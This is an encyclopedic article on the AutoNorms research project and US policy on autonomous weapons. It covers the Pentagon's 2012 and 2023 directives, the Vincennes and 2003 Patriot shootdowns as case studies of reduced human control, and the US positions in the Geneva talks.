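# AutoNorms research on United States practice and policy on autonomous weapons

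## What AutoNorms studies, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive

AutoNorms is a research project in international relations about autonomous weapons, which can pick out a target and attack it without a further human decision. It studies how the design and use of these weapons change what governments and armed forces regard as acceptable in war, particularly how much control over the use of force they expect humans to keep. The project is based at the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark in Odense. The European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for basic research, paid for it with a grant of €1,499,759, according to *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026).

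AutoNorms began work in August 2020. The University of Southern Denmark's *Research areas* page gives July 2025 as the end date, though the team was still presenting its findings at a round table in Florence in March 2026. The original plan, described in CORDIS's *The role of AI in warfare* (CORDIS is the EU's database of research it has funded), was to compare the United States, China, Japan and Russia. The project later added France and India. Its detailed empirical work covers fewer countries, and the announcement of the Florence event, EUI's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and changing international norms* (2026), mentions only China, Russia and the United States.

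The researchers study four settings in each country, which Bode (2020) explained in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms* when the project launched. The military setting covers doctrine, procurement and operations. US doctrine calls for more autonomy, but the Pentagon has also cancelled autonomous weapon programmes because it was reluctant to hand decisions to kill to machines. The transnational political setting is mostly the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The dual-use setting covers civilian technology with military uses, such as the software of self-driving cars, and episodes like the protest by Google employees against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon-funded AI programme. The last setting, popular imagination, covers science fiction and media imagery, which Bode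 thinks help to set the limits of what people find acceptable in a robot weapon.

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, leads the project. She took her doctorate at Tübingen, then worked at the United Nations University in Tokyo and the University of Kent before moving to Denmark with the grant. Tom Watts, her co-author on much of the American material, was an associate researcher on AutoNorms from September 2020 to September 2022, according to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, his April 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry. He then held a fellowship at Royal Holloway, University of London, kept writing with Bode, and has since returned to the Danish centre. Hendrik Huelss, who developed the underlying theory with Bode, is an associate professor there.

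Much of what the team wants to study is secret, so it reads manufacturers' brochures, press releases, technical reports and news coverage, and sits in on UN meetings. Watts told the inquiry that open sources give only a general idea of how a weapon could use autonomy. Outsiders usually cannot verify what the operator does before a strike, so they cannot tell whether a system works as an autonomous weapon.

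### How a practice becomes a norm

AutoNorms uses "norm" to mean an understanding of what is appropriate. Scholars of international relations have mostly looked for norms in law and public debate. Standard cases include the taboo on using nuclear weapons, a moral rule that took hold after states and campaigners had argued for years. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018), which predates the project and supplies its theory, identifies two faults with this approach.

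One fault is that the research starts too late. Before diplomats discuss a weapon, armed forces have often spent decades designing it, testing it and training people to use it, as they did with landmines. Bode and Huelss call such patterned activities practices, and argue that practices can produce norms as well as follow them. The other fault is that most research deals with what the article calls fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern what is morally right. Armed forces also work by procedural norms, which concern what works well in terms of speed, efficiency, obedience to orders and survival. Bode and Huelss suggest that procedural norms can determine what a fundamental norm means in practice, whereas the usual assumption is that they only carry it out.

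The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, shows how this might happen. Air defence designers in the 1960s concluded that human crews would react too slowly to anti-ship missiles that flew low and fast, so they moved tasks from the crew to the machine. The Phalanx entered service in the late 1970s, and once a sailor puts it into automatic mode it can detect, track and engage an incoming missile without immediate human supervision. Bode (2025) points out in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that the Russian AK-630M and the French Crotale also have fully automatic tracking and targeting. Designers made each of these choices to solve a technical problem, but navies then trained crews for the job that was left, which was to switch the system on, watch it and step in if something looked wrong. After some decades of this, watching a machine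 for a few seconds has become an ordinary way for a human to take part in the use of force, although no parliament or conference ever voted for it.

Competition has the same effect. A weapon is slower when a human must receive data, decide and send back a command, and the radio link can be jammed. Bode and Huelss argue that once one state removes that delay, its rivals feel pressure to follow, and what began as an advantage becomes the expected practice. But they also say that military organisations are built around control and that officers dislike ceding it to software, which helps explain those cancelled American programmes.

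A difficulty with the theory is that states may do something often without thinking it right. A navy, for example, might see a ten-second decision as a regrettable necessity. Bode and Huelss accept that the practices they study fall well short of customary international law, which requires dense state practice together with a belief that the law demands or permits it. Their kind of norm requires less, but it still requires some sign of approval. The best evidence is how states talk about their older weapons. According to the project's report to its funder, CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, some states have ignored these systems, some have set them aside because they include human operators, and others have praised them as best practice. Such praise is close to an open statement of a norm, and the United States has come near to it in Geneva by citing the Phalanx as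 a model. The other two reactions are more ambiguous; silence, for example, may mean acceptance or only that nobody wished to raise the subject.

In this vocabulary, calling something a norm does not endorse it. Bode's example, in her interview with Ruigrok, is slavery, which people once treated as normal. Her later writing also renames the two routes. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023) separates norms that grow out of practice from norms that states debate in public. Her 2025 paper distinguishes social norms, which are often unwritten, from legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations. The project's central finding, based largely on its study of air defence, is that practice has produced a social norm that sets a very low minimum for human control.

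### Autonomy, the loop and meaningful human control

States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Under most working definitions, including those of the Red Cross and the Pentagon, a weapon is autonomous if it can select a target and apply force to it without human intervention. It doesn't need artificial intelligence or much sophistication. Watts describes a weapon that, once switched on, strikes whatever matches a target profile people have set in advance. A radar signature can serve as the profile. Britain for a time used a far stricter test, under which a system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" to count as autonomous. Bode and Huelss objected that no weapon likely to appear soon would meet this test, so the definition came close to excluding the problem altogether.

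People in the field often describe the human role by its position relative to a control loop. A human in the loop takes part in choosing the target, as the pilot of a remotely controlled drone does. A human on the loop supervises, and can override, a machine that chooses the target. A human out of the loop has no part in the specific decision. The image is crude, as its critics have said, because people also make decisions about targets when they program a weapon months before anyone fires it. It also leaves out the quality of human involvement, since two operators may both be in the loop even if one has an hour to study a target and the other has a few seconds to accept or reject a target suggested on a screen.

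The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name the missing quality. The organisation Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and supporters of a treaty took it up. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains it as a requirement that humans keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, above all the choice of target and the attack. That leaves open how much is sufficient. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, drew three conditions from research on how people work with machines, and these can be checked against a real weapon and its crew. The operator must understand how the targeting system reaches its decisions, know what is going on in the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise what the machine proposes.

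### What the directive requires

On 21 November 2012, Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which most writers cite as Directive 3000.09. It sets policy for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. Its stated aim is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but excludes cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually.

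The glossary defines three kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected.

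The third category is broad. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide itself to impact, as long as a human decides which target or group to engage. The category also includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the intended target. The classification therefore depends on "target selection", which the directive defines as the determination that a target or group "is to be engaged". Someone must still make a choice, so Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics whom Bode and Huelss quote, goes a little far in calling the result "a distinction without difference". But under this definition an operator has selected a target whether they approve a machine's suggestion after two seconds' thought or after a morning's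 study.

The policy section opens with a clause that later became famous. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". Watts called the standard "ambiguous and possibly elastic", and the wording supports his description, although some of the surrounding requirements are quite concrete. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or request more human input.

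The directive covers testing in a separate enclosure. The services must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and look for unplanned behaviour that emerges only in complex environments. If engineers change the system after its first operational tests, they must test it again to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The services must also write doctrine, train operators and certify that training.

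### Who approves a weapon, and what escapes senior review

Some weapons need the approval of three senior officials: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, they consider the design, safety features, test plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second, they must confirm that the finished weapon, its interface and its training have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment, and that lawyers have completed a full review. In cases of urgent military need, the three can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive any of these requirements except the legal review.

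Weapons in three categories skip this step and go through ordinary procurement.

| Exempt from senior review | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | On an uncrewed vehicle that loses its communications link, the weapon must not pick new targets by itself |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapons for local defence | Only to protect crewed installations and vehicles, and never selecting humans as targets |
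| Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Only against equipment, for example by electronic attack |

The second exemption matters most for AutoNorms. It allows supervised weapons to choose and attack targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which means attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. A Phalanx on a crewed warship fits that description closely. Exempt weapons remain subject to the judgment clause and the testing rules. The Pentagon wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons more than thirty years after it had fielded one, and the policy treated that kind of weapon as routine. Bode and Huelss's theory would predict this sequence, but a cautious official with no theory might have done the same, given a long-serving weapon with a narrow defensive task.

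The directive does not prohibit any class of weapon outright. An autonomous weapon that selected human beings as targets would not be exempt, but officials could still approve it with the three required signatures. Some early readers missed this, including Human Rights Watch, which described the policy as the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, partly because it was due to expire after ten years. Bode and Huelss side with the physicist Mark Gubrud, who replied that expiry dates are routine in Pentagon directives and that the restrictions can be waived under the directive's own terms. Later events support him, since in May 2017 the Department of Defense issued an amended version without the expiry date and described the changes as administrative.

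### Why the United States matters to the project

Bode chose countries that had invested heavily in military AI or had strong AI and robotics industries, and she judged the United States the most open about its pursuit of autonomy. Bode and colleagues note that it was also one of the first states to set up a domestic review process for autonomous weapons. That makes it a good case for a theory about how daily practice differs from stated rules, since many other states had no written rule to compare with their weapons. But researchers who depend on public documents will find more to criticise in a country that publishes them, so a longer list of American examples need not mean that American practice is worse.

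The other reason is US spending. Bode and colleagues describe the United States as the largest spender on technologies associated with autonomous weapons, citing *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (Haner and Garcia, 2019), which names China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the other leading competitors.

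## The 2021 study of human control in air defence systems

The first large body of evidence from AutoNorms appeared in February 2021, six months into the project. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined how people and computers share the work of shooting down missiles and aircraft. They chose air defence because the weapons are old and widespread (about 89 states operate them), while the Geneva talks concentrated on weapons that nobody had yet built. Bode and Watts disagreed that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", as even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a treaty, had written in 2020. The study is advocacy as well as research, since it ends by calling for new international law and was co-published by Drone Wars UK, a British group critical of armed drones.

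### The catalogue and the scale of control

One of the study's two parts is a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have used. Eleven are short-range weapons such as the Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six are built to stop ballistic missiles. Five of the 28 are American: Phalanx, SeaRAM, Patriot, Aegis and THAAD. In all of them, a radar finds an object, a computer works out what it probably is and where to intercept it, and a launcher fires. Most can run in a manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch, or in an automatic mode like the Phalanx's.

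Bode and Watts could not observe operators at work, so they used two rough substitutes for the degree of human control: how quickly a system can fire after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once. Five short-range systems, from the Netherlands, France, Britain and Russia, reportedly need about six seconds to fire. Bode and Watts could not find an exact response time for Patriot, the American system they study most closely, but it can reportedly track 100 targets and guide nine missiles.

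Bode and Watts acknowledge such gaps and ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to critics, and armies rarely publicise failed tests. The rules of engagement, the orders governing when a crew may fire, also change between operations, so a system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use.

To compare systems they borrow a five-level scale from Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics.

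| Level | Who does what | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| a | A human deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | In the loop |
| b | A human chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop |
| c | A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack | On the loop |
| d | A program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack | On the loop |
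| e | A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | Out of the loop |

Bode and Watts argue that the formal difference between levels c and d can disappear when the system works at machine speed. At level c, nothing happens until an operator agrees. To approve a launch properly, the operator has to notice the recommendation, understand it, compare it with other information and then decide. If the whole engagement takes a few seconds, there is no time for the comparison, and the operator can only go along with the computer or stop it, so the approval becomes a time-limited veto.

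This matters for American policy because the 2012 directive makes the same distinction. A level c weapon counts as semi-autonomous, since a human has selected the target, and a level d weapon counts as a supervised autonomous weapon. Bode and Watts do not address one difference that remains even at high speed, which is that a level d system will fire if the operator does nothing and a level c system will not.

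### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The other part of the study looks at accidents, because investigators publish far more about crews after something has gone wrong. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles and had seen little combat at the time. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, the Vincennes was turning hard at high speed in a gunfight with Iranian boats.

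Most of what Aegis recorded was correct. The data tapes described in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) show an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a Mode III identification signal, the type airliners use. But there were two weak points. A separate identification set picked up a single Mode II signal, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had to adjust the set by hand to follow a moving target. The large screens in front of the captain also could not show altitude in real time.

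The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones. An operator labelled the contact an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label. Shortly before the launch, a petty officer began reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his console should have shown it climbing, and by the end he was shouting. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him.

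Seven minutes and five seconds went by between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes and spent much of that time on the gunboats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, put his real window for a decision at less than a minute. (Bode and Watts write that the ship decided to fire four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, which is too short.)

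Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The tapes didn't match what the crew remembered, so he called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist. The medical report raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming reject evidence that doesn't fit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, that identifying the type of aircraft still required human judgment, and that none of the crew was culpable. He held Iran principally responsible. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it. Crowe still asked for more "human engineering" of the displays, including a way to show on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending. He had been misled himself, and first said publicly that the airliner was diving and outside its usual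 air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Bode and Watts do not accept human error as a sufficient explanation, and point to a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, which a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was already using. It reassigned 4474 to another plane. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, uses Rogers's memoir and later research to trace the consequences. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, at least one crew member seems to have typed in that number, and the computer returned data on an aircraft that was descending and accelerating far away over the Gulf of Oman. On this account, the crew read accurate data about the wrong plane, which is a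 fault of design as much as of attention. However, this explains one wrong answer better than it explains repeated reports of a descent, and Crist thought the petty officer could not have been reading from his display.

The Sides had access to the same radar data through a data link but did not have Aegis. Her captain judged that the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft and did not fire. He was also not in a gunfight, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the technology from that of stress. In a later passage, Bode and Watts write that the instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, which contradicts the inquiry and their own earlier account.

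### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy system and fired on the battery.

The Patriot's computer sorts objects by speed, path and point of origin, and shows them to the crew as symbols. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. In the Tornado's case, British investigators found that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew also sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no answer, so everything on their screen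 indicated an enemy missile.

The crew knew little that could have contradicted the system. Patriot specialists knew that its classification was unreliable, and there had been near misses in the 1991 Gulf War and in training, but the Army had treated this as a software fault that it would soon fix and had not warned operators properly. It had also cut training and crew experience between the two wars because it trusted the automatic mode. Some of that trust rested on doubtful figures. Official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991, but a congressional report put the success rate for the whole war below 9 per cent. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training. The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and noted that Patriot crews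 learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Bode and Watts give no estimate of the decision time for the F-18.

The main public American review is the summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. It identified three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating method was "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. The board thought this design would suit heavy missile attacks, but the batteries in Iraq faced nine engagements of enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights. It recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes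 to software, displays and training.

The official experts and Bode and Watts largely agree on this point, but Bode and Watts also argue that Patriot had become the real decision-maker. They rely heavily on John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for many years and who wrote that the requirement for human control could be met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He was referring to a law that, according to Bode and Watts, has applied to missile defences such as Patriot since 1987 and allows lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody ever defined "affirmative human decision", and the 2012 directive similarly left the word "appropriate" undefined.

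The crews' level on the scale is harder to determine. Bode and Watts report that American forces used Patriot in automatic mode in Iraq. One source they quote says that only the final launch decision needs a human in that mode (level c). Another says that the system can open fire without further human action once an operator has made it ready (level d). According to the British account of the Tornado, the Patriot crew launched the missile, so somebody seems to have approved the shot in at least that case.

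### A minimal and impossibly complex role

Bode and Watts also examine two airliner losses that did not involve US forces, those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020. From all the cases, they conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining job is both minimal and impossibly complex. The computer does nearly all the work, but the operator must catch its rare mistakes, which means knowing when to trust it and when to doubt it. Too much trust contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, while operators who doubted every warning would eventually let a real missile through.

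Supervision also weakens the skills it requires. People who watch a screen where nothing happens stop paying close attention, and when something does happen, they may get more information than they can absorb. They have also had little practice at making the decision themselves. Research on automation has documented these problems well, with evidence that does not depend on the accidents in the study.

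The word "meaningless" in the title has two senses. In the first, control is meaningless in a particular engagement if speed, complexity and pressure prevent the operator from deliberating. In the second, control has become less meaningful over time as successive upgrades have moved tasks from the crew to the computer. The cases support the first claim fairly well. The evidence for the second is thinner, because the catalogue traces what manufacturers added to their systems and contains no measurements of what operators did before and after.

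The project's three conditions for real control come from this study. First, operators must understand how the system picks targets, where it is weak, and the situation around them. The Patriot crews did not understand their system in this way, and the crew of the Vincennes did not understand their situation. Second, operators must be able to question the machine's conclusion, which for Bode and Watts ideally means checking it against a source outside the system. Third, it must be possible to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want these conditions written into international law as limits on what states may build, and they warn that even very good training would not guarantee them.

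### Control at the moment of use or across a weapon's life

Bode and Watts chose cases in which something had gone wrong and did not study successful engagements in the same detail, so they can show how control fails but not how often. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the Army itself called unacceptable. But there were 41,000 friendly flights, so Patriot hit about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board also judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably the ninth, and called the missile defence a substantial success. A crew that had stopped to deliberate might have saved the Tornado, but it might also have missed one of those missiles, and a study of accidents is not enough to compare those risks.

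The American cases also fit the argument about speed less neatly than the catalogue does. Rogers ordered the launch himself, after several minutes in which he could have asked for a second look, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so neither was a six-second engagement. The crews mainly lacked good information and a reason to doubt what they had, which supports the three conditions better than it supports the idea of a veto at machine speed. The Vincennes's Aegis system could not identify the type of aircraft, so nothing in the inquiry suggests that it would have avoided shooting down the airliner on its own. This weakens the reading of the Vincennes as a case for more automation, although the sensors correctly showed the airliner climbing when the crew thought otherwise.

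In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, makes the general case for doing without a human in each decision. One of her examples is ship self-defence. She argues that whether such a system works better with a person approving each shot is a question of fact, and that if it works better without one, safety is no reason to insist on the person. Commanders can exercise judgment beforehand. On an Aegis ship they choose "doctrines", settings that allow more autonomy against some threats than against others. Yet she shares much of Bode and Watts's suspicion of the operator's role. Developers test a weapon together with its crew and adjust the display until the crew reliably gives the right answer, and she asks how much control operators have left when designers have steered them in this way. She worries that a show of human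 control will distract from better safeguards, including a decision not to use AI at all for some purposes.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, makes a related argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. She divides a weapon's life into design, operational planning and engagement, and says that people exercise control at each stage. Engineers set the limits of the system's behaviour. Planners decide whether to use it in a city or on the open sea, where there are few civilians to hit. She argues that the weapon loses the speed that justified it if an operator must approve every attack. She concedes that supervision alone is probably not meaningful control, since people can't keep up with a fast machine and lose concentration when it is idle.

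Bode and Watts accept that limits on targets, places and times matter. They put human control at the moment of use first because those limits were supposed to make air defence safe, and in these cases they did not. Designers and planners cannot foresee every situation, so someone has to be able to notice when a situation differs from what was planned for. Fairness is also a concern, because junior operators at the end of the chain tend to get the blame when earlier decisions turn out badly.

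The Patriot case partly supports both sides. The classification rules, faulty friend-or-foe equipment, shortened training and isolated batteries all resulted from decisions people made long before the crew saw the Tornado. Better decisions at those stages might have saved the aircraft without any change in the operator's role, which supports Trabucco's position. But nobody corrected these faults in time, although several were already known, so the crew was the only safeguard left. The evidence is enough to conclude that control at the moment of use is necessary where a system can mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for a target, but not that it is more important than other kinds of control.

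A similar doubt applies to the norm. Bode and Watts infer from states' continued automation after each failure that they have tacitly accepted a reduced human role. But American officials did respond to failures. The Navy spent seven years on research after the Vincennes incident and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays, and after 2003 new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from an Air Force controller before firing. Bode and Watts regard such steps as adjustments that left the basic division of labour unchanged. That seems fair, but the steps also show that the people in charge did not consider everything the systems did appropriate.

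The 2012 directive exempts a Patriot that defends a crewed base in automatic mode from senior review, under the same exemption that covers the Phalanx. If the crew approves each launch, the Patriot counts as semi-autonomous and is also exempt. The directive's other rules on testing, training and displays cover some of what went wrong in 1988 and 2003. But it sets no minimum time for an operator's decision and does not require that the operator be able to check the computer's answer against another source.

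## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in Geneva and in the 2023 directive

In 2012 the judgment clause was an instruction to American weapon designers. Within a few years American diplomats were also using it in Geneva, where many states and campaigners wanted a treaty based on meaningful human control. Bode and colleagues used official statements and working papers to trace the American position there from 2013 to 2022 and compare it with those of China and Russia.

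### From open discussion to opposing a ban

In 2013, the year before the talks began, the United States saw "value in discussing lethal fully autonomous weapons systems" under the UN convention. It was willing to consider the subject in detail, including the criticisms, but wanted to leave out the remotely piloted drones that its forces already used against terrorist groups. In 2014 and 2015, its delegates promoted weapons reviews, in which a state's own officials and lawyers examine a new weapon before its forces use it. The delegates could show other governments the procedure in Directive 3000.09 as an example.

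By 2018 the delegation was putting more weight on the benefits of autonomy. It argued that autonomous functions could make strikes more accurate, spare civilians and extend commanders' control, and that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. It also called for a "reality-based" discussion and held that nobody could assess a weapon's ethics or legality without considering the setting in which forces would use it. In 2019 the states in Geneva agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including one on human-machine interaction. A treaty there requires consensus, so any state can block one, and Bode and colleagues write that the United States and Russia in effect used this rule as a veto.

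AutoNorms researchers connect the American shift to rivalry with China and Russia. In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay militarily ahead of both countries through new technology, especially AI, robotics and autonomous systems. The researchers argue that these priorities left American delegates less room to discuss possible problems with the weapons. The dates only partly support this. The Pentagon wrote the judgment clause two years before Hagel's speech, so the strategy cannot explain the wording, though it may well explain why diplomats later resisted anything stricter.

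China and Russia protected their own programmes in other ways. China supports a ban, but its 2018 definition of the weapons to be banned covered only those that cannot be switched off and can learn beyond human expectations. Russia opposes any new rule and calls the discussion premature. In Bode and colleagues' view, the United States offered a standard that could shape the debate without binding it. They infer this motive from public texts, mainly a paper in which the US delegation explained what "appropriate" means.

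### The 2018 working paper

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, which the United States submitted in August 2018, describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because the right level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and the setting, and even between two functions of the same weapon. The paper argues that less human involvement is sometimes better, as with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It predicts more such cases as the technology improves.

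It then distinguishes judgment from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon, but if he presses a button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike, he exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control but gets the result he wants. For the United States, the key question is whether the machine carries out what commanders and operators intend.

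People can therefore exercise judgment without choosing each target. They might confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters, much as they would aim artillery at it. Or they might program it to attack only the sources of signals that civilian objects do not normally emit, such as enemy radar signals. The commander must still make the legal decisions about the attack and remains responsible for them.

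The reflexive button-presser closely resembles the air defence operator Bode and Watts described three years later. The paper recognises the problem in general but treats the air defence systems as examples of good practice. It mentions Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft only briefly, as evidence that failures often come from operator error and that better training and closer attention to procedure could prevent them. The Defense Science Board had drawn lessons about the equipment as well as the crews.

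The United States objected to "human control" as a standard because states mean different things by it, and because controls differ so much between weapons that a rule for one may have little relevance to another. It also argued that existing treaties protect civilians by requiring attackers to distinguish them from combatants and to avoid excessive harm, and that control is at most a means to those ends. Any new standard might also become obsolete soon after states agreed on it, so the United States said they should exchange practices and review their own weapons instead.

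The first objection applies equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the paper deliberately leaves open. The point about obsolescence is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against a general requirement, such as that an operator must be able to stop an attack.

### Machine guardians and public fears

In a 2023 article, Watts and Bode asked whether the US government had drawn on the stories in the Terminator films, which opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke. They interpreted the stories about intelligent machines in the first two films, then looked for them in the written US contributions to the Geneva talks from 2014 to 2022. They found the hopeful kind, like that of the "good" Terminator in the second film, which protects its human companions, obeys them and uses force with superhuman precision. The United States presented autonomous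 weapons in much the same way, as what Watts and Bode call "machine guardians". They conclude that both supporters and opponents of regulation can use the films.

The 2018 paper fits this description well because it emphasizes accuracy and carrying out human intentions. But this resemblance does not show that the films influenced the papers. A military lawyer defending a new weapon would probably stress the same qualities without having seen either film.

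A later study looked at the public. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, used the polling company YouGov to put ten questions to about 500 adults in each of four countries in December 2022 and January 2023. They had planned to include China and Russia, but the authorities there did not give YouGov the legal approval it needed, so France and India took their place beside Japan and the United States. The questionnaire described four stories about AI in war:

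- Dominance, in which smarter weapons attack and protect people
- Uprising, in which a superintelligence overthrows its creators
- Alienation, in which machines raise doubts about what it means to be human
- Gratification, in which machines serve as companions and guardians

Most of the 511 American respondents knew these stories. The dominance story had influenced them most, followed by the uprising story. About 51 per cent said that popular culture had affected their thinking on whether to regulate such weapons, but 42 per cent answered "I don't know" to the open question about how. The other American answers were mostly negative. They expressed worry about unreliable technology and the wrong people using it, and showed little sign of hoping that AI would let the United States dominate other countries.

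The survey provides little evidence about what causes these attitudes, and Bode and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They chose an interpretive design, did not aim to generalise, and concede that some questions required a lot of introspection. Neither of the two questions on regulation asked people whether they wanted it, so the finding that most respondents favour it depends on those who volunteered an opinion. Still, the guardian described in the official papers hardly appears in the American answers.

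### What changed in January 2023

The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, attributed the timing to bureaucracy, since the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. According to Breaking Defense (2023), he described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". An unnamed official quoted in the department's announcement called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

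*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) is a more detailed, line-by-line commentary written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive, so he is not neutral, but he points out where the new text is looser as well as where it is stricter.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design must allow "appropriate levels" | Same standard, still undefined |
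| Person using the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Approval before development | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman |
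| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
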